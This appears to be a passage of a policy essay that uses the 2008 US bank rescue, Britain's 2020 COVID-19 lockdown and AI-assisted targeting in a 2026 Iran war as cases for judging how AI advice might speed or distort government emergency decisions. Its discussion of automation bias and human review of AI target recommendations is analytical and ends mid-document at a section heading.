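Swagel recalls that most of the negotiation concerned executive pay and the rights to buy shares. He argues that some of Congress's demands were counterproductive, such as the rule that barred the Treasury from paying more for an asset than its seller had paid. A hedge fund that bought bad assets cheaply from a bank could therefore not resell them to the Treasury at a profit, even though the scheme was meant to get such assets off banks' books. Swagel is defending his own department's plan, but his example shows that longer bargaining does not improve every clause.

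After the House rejected the bill, the Senate largely kept the existing text and added provisions that might win votes. Posner and Vermeule count $150 billion in tax breaks, mostly unrelated to the crisis. One provision, listed in Vote Smart's *See How Your Politicians Voted*, let people over 70½ give up to $100,000 from their retirement accounts to charity tax-free. The Senate also made a change that concerned banks, temporarily raising the limit on insured deposits from $100,000 to $250,000. Nearly all the new safeguards were therefore in the bill by 28 September, eight days after the proposal, and Congress spent the remaining five days finding a majority.

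The final vote had 58 more votes in favor than the failed one. The market fall and the tax breaks both came between the two votes, and it is impossible to tell from the voting record how much each one mattered. The president's party still voted against the bill, 108 to 91.

### What the overseers found

The new bodies had limited powers. *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act* (Copeland, 2008), an analysis written for Congress within a month of the law, found that their duties overlapped and that neither the board nor the panel could issue subpoenas. The Treasury secretary also sat on the board that reviewed the secretary's decisions. Congress had designed several of the rules for purchases of mortgage assets, but the Treasury was using the first money to buy shares in banks.

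Paulson had changed the plan within ten days of the law, as confidence in the banks kept falling. Early in 2009 the Congressional Oversight Panel concluded that the Treasury had paid too much for the shares. The panel's report, quoted by 6abc, said that offering every bank the same price had in effect given weaker banks larger subsidies. The panel's chair, Elizabeth Warren, told senators that there might be good reasons for overpaying, but that without a clear explanation "we can't know that", ABC13 reported. According to Swagel, the government had no legal power to force capital on a healthy bank, so it had to offer terms that no bank would want to refuse. The panel held officials to account only after the Treasury had bought the shares.

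In its final report, the Congressional Oversight Panel (2011) said the programme had given markets critical support at a moment of great uncertainty. The official estimate of its cost had fallen from $356 billion to $25 billion, partly because schemes to prevent foreclosures, which could have cost $50 billion, had largely failed to start. The panel therefore did not treat the saving purely as a success. It also warned that very large banks might now take bigger risks because they expected another rescue.

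The panel described a public "stigma" around the programme and anger that increasingly limited what the Treasury could do. Many people thought the government had saved banks and carmakers while doing little for the unemployed or for families losing their homes. Congress had formally consented by vote, but the programme's perceived legitimacy stayed low.

Congress made larger corrections than its overseers could. In 2009 it tightened the limits on bonuses at rescued firms, and in 2010 it cut the $700 billion ceiling to $475 billion and barred new programmes. The power to buy assets ended in October 2010. These changes are good evidence that a legislature can amend an emergency measure, but they mostly affected future actions. The bonus rules, for instance, exempted payments that firms already owed under contracts signed by 11 February 2009.

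### Where the time went, and what AI could have saved

Sixteen days passed between Paulson's decision to go to Congress and the president's signature. The breakdown of those days below is an estimate. The dates of the main events are on record, but the two days for rewriting the bill are a guess, and some bargaining surely continued on the days counted as voting.

| Activity | Estimated days | Basis |
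|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 1 | 17 to 18 September, reusing the options from the spring |
| Drafting | 4 | Two for the proposal, perhaps two for later rewriting |
| Bargaining | 8 | 20 to 28 September and 29 September to 1 October, less the rewriting |
| Voting | 3 | 28 to 29 September and 1 to 3 October |

If AI had done all the analysis and drafting instantly, the law would have taken 11 days instead of 16. The saving would probably have been smaller, because lawyers could rewrite some clauses while the leaders argued about others. If all the rewriting overlapped with bargaining, AI would have saved only three days. Drafting was already fast. By about 22 September the administration, the Senate and the House each had their own version, and the law firm Willkie (2008) did not list the differences in its memo because it expected the texts to change again within days or hours.

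AI might also have shortened the bargaining by comparing the rival versions for every member of Congress, or by explaining what a credit freeze would do to employers in each member's district. Swagel accepts that the Treasury did not try hard enough to explain its plan to the public. If better explanations had won the vote of 29 September, the law might have passed a few days earlier. But many opponents understood the plan and objected to rescuing bankers at taxpayers' expense, or to giving one official so much money and discretion. A clearer briefing would not have removed those objections.

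Better analysis could even have made consent harder to get. Many academic economists were already urging the government to buy stakes in banks, which it eventually did. Swagel thinks no House Republican would have voted for this if Paulson had asked for it at the start, because opponents would have called it nationalisation. An AI system that recommended the better policy in September would have given Paulson a plan that Congress was likely to reject.

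AI could probably have helped more before and after those sixteen days than during them. The Treasury did not foresee the run on money market funds, and an earlier warning would have given everyone more time, provided that Congress believed it. No money reached a bank until 25 days after the law passed. Officials spent some of that time redesigning the programme, and AI might have helped them do it faster.

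### Did Congress really decide?

Posner and Vermeule think instead that Congress, as usual in a crisis, had no real alternative to handing power to the executive, so over the two weeks it mostly ratified a decision the Treasury had already made. They point out that the final law widened the range of assets the Treasury could buy, and that the new overseers had no power to make the Treasury do anything.

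The carmaker rescue supports them. The White House asked Congress for a law to rescue the car industry, and Congress did not pass one. The Treasury then used the bank money to rescue the carmakers without Congress's consent, relying on a definition of "financial institution" that covered "any institution, including, but not limited to," banks and similar firms. The purchase of bank shares is a milder case. Swagel denies that it was a trick, and notes that even the three-page draft allowed the Treasury to buy shares in companies that issued mortgages.

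The vote of 29 September is harder to fit into their account, because a legislature with no choice would not have defeated a bill that the president and its own leaders supported. Congress could clearly refuse, but while markets were falling it held out for only four days before passing much the same bill with extra tax breaks. Its refusal also added few limits on the Treasury, which had accepted most of those in the final law before the vote.

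The government took its fastest actions without asking Congress. The Federal Reserve lent to AIG the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, using emergency powers from a 1932 statute. On 19 September the Treasury guaranteed money market funds out of an existing emergency fund. Both steps took days or less because an earlier Congress had granted the legal power, although no legislator in 1932 had voted on rescuing an insurer with $1 trillion in assets. This general permission to act was much looser than advance authorisation for a specific action under a stated condition.

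Critics thought that officials stretched their legal powers. Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis* quotes Paul Volcker, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, as saying that the March rescue of Bear Stearns had gone to "the very edge of its lawful and implied powers". The New Rambler's *Crisis Lawyering* reviews a book by the political scientist Philip Wallach, who concludes that officials "often sought legitimacy as an afterthought". Accountability also suffered. Swagel recalls that politicians took some time to realise that the Federal Reserve had in effect taken on the losses from $29 billion of Bear Stearns's doubtful assets.

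These quick measures also gave Congress time to deliberate. Without the loan to AIG and the guarantee for money market funds, Congress might not have had two weeks for hearings and votes. The government had done the same in July, when the Federal Reserve authorised temporary loans to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac while Congress considered a permanent rescue. That rescue became law 17 days after Paulson publicly requested it.

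Congress can act faster than it did in either case. It authorised military force within a week of the attacks of 11 September 2001, although the Patriot Act, a longer and more complicated law, took 45 days. Posner and Vermeule attribute the greater resistance in 2008 partly to the Bush administration's loss of popularity and credibility since 2001, and partly to disagreement over who would gain from a bank rescue and who would pay. If they are right, the minimum time for consent depends on how far legislators trust the people asking for power, and a more trusting Congress could have approved the rescue in less than two weeks. If an AI system had produced a plan faster, the same Congress would still have had to approve it, and would also have had to decide whether to trust the AI.

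## Britain's first COVID-19 lockdown: expert models and a late decision

In the 2008 rescue, officials had a plan within days and then spent two weeks winning Congress's consent. When COVID-19 reached Britain in early 2020, an existing law let ministers order people to stay at home without asking Parliament first. They still didn't do so until nine weeks after their scientific advisers first met. Those advisers relied heavily on epidemic models, which simulate how a disease spreads and how much measures such as closing schools would slow it. Few ministers could check the models themselves, so they were in much the same position as a government taking advice from AI.

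The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Baroness Hallett, gives the fullest account of how the UK government and the three devolved governments made their decisions (Hallett, 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). These are the main events for England.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 January | Scientific advisers hold their first meeting |
| 2 March | Boris Johnson, the prime minister, first chairs the emergency committee, COBR |
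| 12 March | Government asks people with symptoms to stay at home for seven days |
| 13 March | Evidence shows that cases are several times higher than estimated |
| 16 March | Government advises household quarantine and social distancing |
| 18 March | Government announces that schools will close |
| 20 March | Government tells pubs, restaurants and gyms to close |
| 23 March | Johnson tells the public to stay at home |
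| 26 March | Lockdown becomes law in England |
| 4 May | House of Commons first debates the lockdown regulations |

### What the modellers told ministers

University teams compared their models in a group called SPI-M-O. That group reported to SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which combined the modelling with other evidence and recorded an agreed view in its minutes. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, then briefed Johnson. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, estimated that reaching agreement added at most two days.

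Ministers had an alarming estimate early on. SAGE's minutes for 27 February describe a worst case in which 80% of the population caught the virus and 1% of those infected died, meaning more than 500,000 deaths. But the modellers were slow to examine a lockdown. The modeller John Edmunds told the Inquiry that he had not known whether such radical measures were politically acceptable, so the group spent less time on them in early March than it should have. The government had not clearly told the scientists what it wanted to achieve or what it had ruled out.

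Ministers therefore at first chose from milder options. A paper for COBR from the first half of March, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published, covered measures such as 14 days at home for any household with symptoms and much less social contact for people over 70. It estimated that the full set, introduced at the right times, would cut deaths by 35–50% and peak demand for hospital beds by 50–70%. In SAGE's worst case, a 50% cut would still have left over 250,000 people dead.

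The plan was to slow the epidemic without stopping it, and to time each measure carefully. Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, later said advisers had warned ministers against acting "too early" in case they lost public confidence (The Independent, *Ministers were warned not to bring in Covid interventions ‘too early’*). Vallance told the Inquiry the scientists had been "wrong" to think they could control the wave so precisely (BBC News).

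Their advice changed when they found that the epidemic was growing much faster than they had assumed. Vallance told MPs in July 2020 that infections were doubling every three days instead of every six or seven (quoted on the blog julesandjames, 2023). Neil Ferguson, who led the modelling at Imperial College London, told MPs that the doubling time was three to four days, compared with an earlier estimate of five to six (Medical Xpress, 2020). By 13 March it was also clear that the existing approach could overwhelm hospitals, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*.

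That weekend Johnson's aides worked through the problem on whiteboards in Downing Street. Photographs in BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* show a hand-drawn graph projecting more than 100,000 deaths in hospital corridors. The head of the AI company Faculty was in the room, so the government had technical help by then. On 16 March Ferguson's team published a paper estimating that even the milder strategy would lead to about 250,000 deaths in Great Britain. SAGE now wanted the remaining measures introduced as soon as possible. The government began with advice to the public and made staying at home compulsory a week later.

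### What a day's delay costs

If infections double every d days, a delay of t days multiplies them by

2^(t/d)

If a lockdown makes the epidemic shrink at the same rate no matter when the lockdown starts, the number of deaths is roughly proportional to the number of infections on the day it starts.

| Doubling time | Effect of one day's delay on infections | Effect of one week's delay | Share avoided by acting a week earlier |
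|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 26% more | 5.0 times as many | 80% |
| 4 days | 19% more | 3.4 times as many | 70% |
| 6 days | 12% more | 2.2 times as many | 55% |

A government that waited a week for better data would face about twice as many infections at the growth rate the advisers first assumed, but three to five times as many at the true rate. Underestimating the growth rate also makes it hard to see how far an epidemic has already spread. After four weeks, an outbreak that doubles every three days is about 25 times as large as one that started at the same size but doubles every six.

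In his private notes that July, Vallance wrote that Johnson had "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Hallett records that many other ministers also lacked confidence with technical material.

### How many deaths an earlier lockdown would have avoided

The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have started a week earlier, and that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. The number comes from later work by Ferguson and colleagues, who fitted a model of the virus in care homes and the wider community to regional data for England, then ran it again with earlier measures. In the simulation, first-wave deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% range of 15,900 to 38,400 for the lower figure. Earlier measures might therefore have prevented as few as 10,000 deaths or as many as 33,000.

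Spread evenly over seven days of delay, 23,000 deaths is about 3,300 per day, but later days added more deaths because the epidemic was larger. If the number added rose by a constant percentage each day, the first day of delay added about 2,500 deaths and the seventh about 4,300.

In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected to how the Inquiry had presented the estimate. The executive summary said that modelling had "established" the reduction. The regulator's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* argued that this word overstated what a model can show. The regulator had also asked Ferguson which measures the model had brought forward. The model had moved both the compulsory lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March to earlier dates, but the summary described only an earlier lockdown.

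The Inquiry's secretary, Connah (2026), accepted the first criticism in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, conceding that "established" was too definitive and noting that the report itself says an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. On the second, Connah replied that the scientific paper had not made the point about voluntary measures clear, and that the finding about timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model.

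The second criticism matters more for judging ministers. To achieve the modelled saving, they would have had to introduce voluntary measures on 9 March, four days before the evidence showed that their strategy was failing. Locking down on 16 March without those earlier measures would probably have saved fewer lives than modelled, though perhaps still many thousands.

Other researchers dispute the model itself. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used confirmed cases to estimate that measures a week earlier would have led to 74% fewer cases and 34,000 fewer deaths, a larger effect than Imperial found. In the formula above, a 74% cut implies a doubling time of 3.6 days, close to the one Ferguson reported to MPs, while the Imperial result implies about seven and a half days. The formula need not match the Imperial model, because it leaves out much that the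 model includes, such as separate outbreaks in care homes. Even so, the choice of method changes the estimate by 11,000 deaths.

The statistician Simon Wood thinks the estimate may be much too high. He worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded that new infections were probably already falling before the lockdown began. He and a colleague, Ernst Wit, then reworked the Imperial model and reached the same conclusion. If they are right, people had changed their behaviour enough to bring infections down without a legal order. BBC News reported that Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who sat on the modelling group, also told the Inquiry that the stay-at-home order was "never necessary". Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of treating speculative modelling as settled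 fact.

Wood's argument is a stronger objection to making measures compulsory than to acting sooner. If voluntary measures were enough to make infections fall, introducing them earlier would also have saved lives. The Inquiry accepts that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

### What Parliament did

Parliament was passing an emergency law during these weeks, but the lockdown did not depend on it. The Coronavirus Act 2020 dealt mostly with other matters, such as registering extra health workers, holding court hearings by video and paying statutory sick pay sooner. The government introduced the bill, which ran to more than 300 pages, on 19 March. The Commons passed it in one day, 23 March, without a formal vote. The House of Lords took two days, and the bill became law on 25 March.

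Most of the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers were due to expire after two years, although ministers could end them sooner or extend them by up to six months at a time. MPs thought two years was too long to go without a vote, so the government added a vote every six months. If the Commons voted against renewal, ministers had to end the powers within 21 days. Ministers also had to report every two months on which powers were in force. MPs renewed the powers by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021, but they could only keep or reject them as a whole.

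The lockdown rested on the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which Parliament had amended in 2008 to cover new epidemics. In an urgent case, a minister could bring regulations into force at once, but they would lapse unless both Houses approved them within 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, made the regulations on 26 March, the day after MPs had left for an early Easter break. The Commons did not debate them until 4 May. By then, leaving home without a reasonable excuse had been a criminal offence for 39 days. MPs could accept or reject the regulations but not amend them.

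Ministers went on making rules in this way for months. In September the Speaker of the Commons, Lindsay Hoyle, called their use of these powers "totally unsatisfactory" and complained that ministers often published important rules only hours before the rules took effect. The businessman Simon Dolan challenged the lockdown regulations in court. The Court of Appeal ruled in December that the 1984 Act permitted them, but the government had already repealed them in July, so even a victory for Dolan could not have freed anyone from them.

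The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 would have allowed the same speed with more parliamentary control. Under the Act, ministers can make emergency regulations immediately, but these lapse within seven days unless Parliament approves them, and Parliament can amend them. The government argued that the Act was meant for sudden emergencies in which no other legislation would do.

Parliament could probably have voted on the lockdown beforehand without delaying it. Three days passed between Johnson's broadcast and the regulations, and Parliament sat on the first two, but it had no text to debate because officials had not written one in advance. Once ministers agreed to seek approval beforehand for national measures where possible, the process was quick. Johnson announced England's second lockdown on 31 October, the Commons approved it by 516 votes to 38 on 4 November, and it began the next day.

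### Where the nine weeks went

| Period | Days | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January to 13 March | 51 | Poor data, wrong estimates and a lack of urgency |
| 13 to 23 March | 10 | Ministers changed strategy, tried voluntary measures and decided on compulsion |
| 23 to 26 March | 3 | Officials turned the announcement into regulations |

None of the 64 days were spent waiting for Parliament. The last three days probably had little effect on the spread of the virus, because most people started staying at home when Johnson asked them to. But the police were unsure what they could enforce during those three days, and the Inquiry found that confusion between advice and law undermined trust.

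Honest doubt and slowness are hardest to separate in the longest period. Britain could test few people, so the virus spread unseen, and the Department of Health and Social Care gave misleading assurances about how well prepared the country was. But poor data do not explain all of the delay. Presenting the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, Hallett called February "a lost month". Johnson did not chair COBR until March, and neither COBR nor the Cabinet met during the mid-February school holiday, according to Ireland (2025), in *Government response to COVID-19 was ‘too little too late’, inquiry concludes*. Officials could have drafted lockdown regulations in those weeks without knowing the doubling time.

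In the ten days after 13 March, ministers knew that their strategy had failed. They had some reason to wait and see whether voluntary measures would work, and Wood's analysis suggests that those measures may have been working. But ministers could not find out quickly, because infected people take days to fall ill, and those who die usually do so weeks after infection. Waiting to see how the 16 March advice affected deaths would have taken until some time in April, and by then a failure would have done great harm.

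### Would better or faster machine advice have helped?

Faster calculation alone would have saved little time, because each team could already run its model quickly enough and agreeing on advice took only two of the 64 days. The models went wrong because they relied on what the UK Government's *Chapter 5*, a later technical review, calls "sparse, messy evidence". An AI system would have given the same bad advice sooner if it had assumed the same six-day doubling time.

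A better system might have detected the mistake earlier by comparing each day's hospital admissions with the forecast, and warned that the epidemic was ahead of it. If that warning had come three days sooner, and every later step had also happened three days sooner, there would have been about 12,000 fewer deaths at the daily growth rate used above. This figure is subject to the same doubts as the Imperial estimate, but it suggests that even a modest improvement in detection can matter more than any improvement in drafting or computing speed.

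AI might also have given ministers more options in early March. Edmunds and his colleagues had limited time and guessed which policies ministers would tolerate, whereas an AI system could have modelled a lockdown alongside every milder option. But someone would still have had to ask it to model a lockdown, and officials might not have thought to. Whitty called a legal order to stay at home the "big new idea" of the pandemic, according to BBC News' *Between emergencies, you have to kind of elbow your way in*.

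AI could have made other weaknesses worse. The models mostly treated people's behaviour as fixed unless a government measure changed it, because nobody could reliably predict how people would act when frightened. Ministers often mistook scenarios, which describe what would happen under stated assumptions, for forecasts. Whitty regretted that SAGE had not routinely said how confident it was. A fluent AI summary with no statement of confidence would invite the same mistake, and ministers would receive many more such summaries.

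Relying on one system is also risky. SPI-M-O compared models from several universities, but Leon Danon, a member, thought two institutions dominated it and a broader group would have given more robust advice. Woolhouse complained that SAGE's search for consensus hid minority views and narrowed the options ministers saw. If every department consulted the same AI model, their agreement would be little evidence that it was right. Asking several different systems would help, provided someone told ministers where the systems disagreed.

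By 16 March the advisers were calling for more measures, but ministers took another week to impose a lockdown. Advice can only partly overcome such hesitation. An AI assistant that explained doubling times to Johnson might have shortened the delay, but it might equally have given him good arguments for waiting.

### The choices that no model could make

The epidemic models estimated infections, hospital admissions and deaths, but not the effects of a lockdown on jobs or schooling, which were outside SAGE's role. The government had no equivalent body for economics. The Treasury never produced an overall estimate of the cost of locking down or of not locking down. Clare Lombardelli, its chief economic adviser, said there was no "ready-made tool kit" and that too much was unknown, including how people would behave.

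Better models could fill part of this gap. They might forecast how much learning a child would lose in a term at home, or how many small businesses would close. But ministers would still have to decide how much lost schooling to accept to prevent a given number of deaths. Older people faced the greatest danger from the virus, while much of the harm from the restrictions fell on children and people who could not work from home. As in the data-centre example, whoever decides how a model should weigh such goals makes the political decision.

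Liberty raises a further difficulty, because its value does not depend only on results. Even people who would have stayed at home anyway may object to a law that makes it a crime to visit their parents. A model's prediction of how many people will comply cannot settle whether the state may compel them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) records that, before the lockdown, none of the four governments had examined its wider effects seriously enough, especially on vulnerable people and children.

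### "Following the science"

Ministers often described their decisions as if scientists had made them. Some version of the phrase "following the science" came up at 15 of the UK government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April. But Johnson told the Inquiry that after talking to Whitty on 28 February he could see that many of the choices were moral and political dilemmas that only elected politicians could resolve.

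Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister at the time, defended the phrase, arguing that politicians considered the scientists' advice and then made the decisions themselves, so nobody shifted any responsibility. That may be how the decisions were made, but the phrase gave the public a different impression. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, called it a "shield" that ministers could use to hide their part in unpopular decisions. Hallett agreed that it obscured ministers' accountability, and thought it might have contributed to the abuse that some scientists suffered.

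Secrecy made the problem worse. The government published its first batch of SAGE papers on 20 March, the names of most participants on 4 May and the minutes on 29 May. Until then, outsiders who wanted to challenge the lockdown or its lateness could not see most of the science that ministers said they were following. Vallance later said the papers and minutes should have been public from the start. Publishing them would not have slowed the response, since SAGE had already written them.

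"Following the AI" would protect ministers from blame even better than "following the science", because they could present the system as neutral and few people could prove otherwise. By the end of July 2020, the scientists Ferguson and Vallance had both answered for their part by explaining to a committee of MPs what the modellers had got wrong. If the advice had come from an AI system, the committee would have had to question an official who had not produced it and might not have understood it.

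## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war: human approval at high speed

The US military already uses AI recommendations for some of the gravest decisions a government can make. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and American officers chose targets with help from an AI system called Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House's count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that Maven supported almost all of the US strikes. This is the largest known use of AI recommendations for such serious decisions under time pressure, with a person formally making each one.

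Choosing a target differs from making policy. A legislature may authorise a war, but it does not vote on individual buildings. The people inside a building usually have no chance to object before a strike, and nobody can undo their deaths afterwards. Only someone inside the military can challenge a strike in time, such as an analyst who doubts that the records identify the target correctly. Commanders also choose thousands of targets, whereas Congress voted on one bank rescue.

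The war is therefore a poor guide to how a parliament would use AI, but much better evidence of what happens to human approval when software produces recommendations faster than people could. Targeting decisions also clearly belong to what Engin and colleagues call the non-delegable core, because they are coercive and irreversible.

### From data to strike order

Project Maven began in 2017, when American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Its main product is now the Maven Smart System, a software platform built by Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. The platform gathers data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence documents onto one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models then mark possible targets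 with yellow boxes, and analysts check the labels.

Anthropic's Claude, the language model used in the Iran war, let analysts question the data in ordinary English and look for patterns over time. According to Klare, commanders can ask for lists of targets of a given type, such as radar stations, ranked by importance. Maven also suggests which aircraft or missile unit should attack, comparing flight time, distance and fuel. A user can then order the strike from the same screen. This is the middle level of reliance, in which the system recommends and a human approves.

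Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. These are round numbers from someone with a stake in the project, but they show that automating data gathering could bring a large and fairly harmless gain in speed. By Amdahl's law, a system that gathered all the data instantly would make the whole job 33 times as fast (1/0.03) without shortening the analysis. Any further gain would have to come from reducing the time people spend thinking.

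Other estimates of the gain are also large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models added a further factor of five. If those gains multiply, the speed-up k is 50. None of these figures measures how long a person takes to judge whether a target is lawful.

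Military reviewers work under the commander who wants the targets approved, so the commander can shorten their review, and faster analysis gives the commander a reason to do so. The Treasury had no such power over how long Congress took in the bank rescue.

### How long a reviewer could spend on each target

CSIS reports the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before the system existed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a briefing on 11 March that AI helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". He also said humans would always make the final decision on what to strike.

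That statement is compatible with very different amounts of human attention. The time each reviewer could give to a target is

(number of reviewers × hours each one works) / (number of targets × reviewers per target)

For 1,000 targets, the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Time per target |
|---|---|
| One officer reviews everything, working for 24 hours | 1.4 minutes |
| 20 reviewers work 12 hours each, and two must see each target | 7 minutes |
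| 20 reviewers work 12 hours each, and one must see each target | 14 minutes |
| The same 20 reviewers spread the work over 30 days before the war | 7 hours |

The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets, how long they worked or how many had to review each target. It has also not said how many targets officers had approved before the war began, or whether a senior commander approved them one at a time or as a list. Many targets on the first day were probably fixed sites that planners had chosen long before, and for those, estimates of review time based on a single day are too low. Review of a missile launcher that a drone spotted that morning could have taken less than 14 minutes.

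Some targets also take much more work to review than others, which an average doesn't show. A reviewer may need only a glance to check a radar station in an empty desert, but has to find out who uses a building beside a school.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were in class. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the death toll at 182.

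The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes satellite images from 2013 that show the two sharing a compound, and images from 2016 that show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. American records still listed the school building as a military facility.

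An intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the military's systems were not connected and the note never reached the people choosing targets, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote in a letter to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target, although publicly available data clearly showed it was a school.

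In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports for CNN that the databases also carried more general warnings that information about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed those warnings and approved the strikes. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

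The missile was almost certainly American. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had reached that conclusion, and Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, writes that Cooper conceded in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Several separate news investigations also found that the target record was old. The claim that commanders knowingly bypassed warnings is much less well established because it rests on anonymous sources, although it fits the other evidence.

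In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and that its forces had acted recklessly, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). News accounts differ in how they quote the mission on which war crime the strike was. In *UN Report*, Anzalone (2026) writes that the mission thought the United States had deliberately aimed at the school building, and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. This is consistent with a mistake about what the building was, since a crew can deliberately hit a building that was wrongly put on the target list.

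### Whether AI contributed to the mistake

People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven recommended the school as a target on the first day, according to a summary by EconoTimes. They said that some Central Command staff trusted the system's recommendations too much, and that work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it had taken in earlier wars. They did not claim that software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call, but this was his assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

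Other officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they thought was an ordinary human one. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that AI mostly helps the military find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound would have been a "deliberate" target, which planners select in advance from intelligence and satellite images. On this account, the database already contained the mistake before anyone used Maven.

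Both accounts can be true. Maven could have recommended a school without misreading an image, by giving a high rank to a site that the database listed as a naval facility. The danger is that an officer then treats the recommendation as a second piece of evidence that the site is military, when it is based on the same database entry.

Pentagon data from 2024, which Air Force Times cites, put Maven's accuracy at recognising objects at roughly 60%, against 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in poor conditions. These widely quoted figures do not help to settle the matter, because they measure how well the software labelled objects in images two years before the war, and people were supposed to check those labels. They do not show that 40% of the strikes in Iran hit the wrong thing. The error at the school was also of a different kind, because the building was where the records placed it and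 only its use had changed.

Haste is a stronger explanation, but the target did not require it, because a school cannot move. Officials also had plenty of time to correct the record, since the fence had been visible from space for about ten years and the analyst's note was nearly seven years old. The United States and Israel chose when to begin their campaign. Commanders could have left the oldest records off the first day's list and checked them during the following week, and they would have lost little if those sites were buildings that would still be there.

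Bloomberg reported that the military's specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and linked this partly to cuts in their team. The Pentagon had sharply scaled back its civilian-protection office before the war, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The military therefore had fewer people to check for civilians, even though it had far more targets to review.

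### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. It can have large effects even when people know the machine may be wrong.

*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which volunteers had to tell enemies from civilians in aerial images. Volunteers saw a quick series of labelled images, then one of the images again without its label, and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave random advice. When it disagreed with them, volunteers changed their minds in 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in another. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the advice to about 50% after it, which is no better than chance.

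This setting resembles targeting in its subject, but the people in it were civilians with no training and no way to look for more evidence. Deciding before they saw the machine's answer did not protect them from automation bias, though this is a common suggestion for avoiding it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short training course could increase their trust in AI without improving their ability to judge when its advice is reliable.

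The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rieger and Manzey (2022) had people search X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, some with an automated aid and some without. The shorter time reduced accuracy for everyone when the aid's advice came before the search, but only for people without the aid when the advice came afterward. Time pressure does not always make people defer more to a machine. But people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, so adding a human did not reliably improve accuracy.

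In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested whether people miss problems that an automated aid fails to mention and whether they follow its wrong recommendations. They put 80 students in a simple flight simulator with reliable instruments and also gave half of them an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, students who had it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. When the aid recommended something that the instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it 65% of the time.

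Bloomberg's sources describe the second kind of failure at Central Command. The first could be just as serious for civilians. If a system displays no warning that a building is a school, a reviewer may stop checking whether it is one.

None of these experiments measured how American officers behaved in the war. Officers have more training than students, and they know that lives depend on them. They also work longer hours and answer to commanders who want targets.

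### Human targeting without AI also fails

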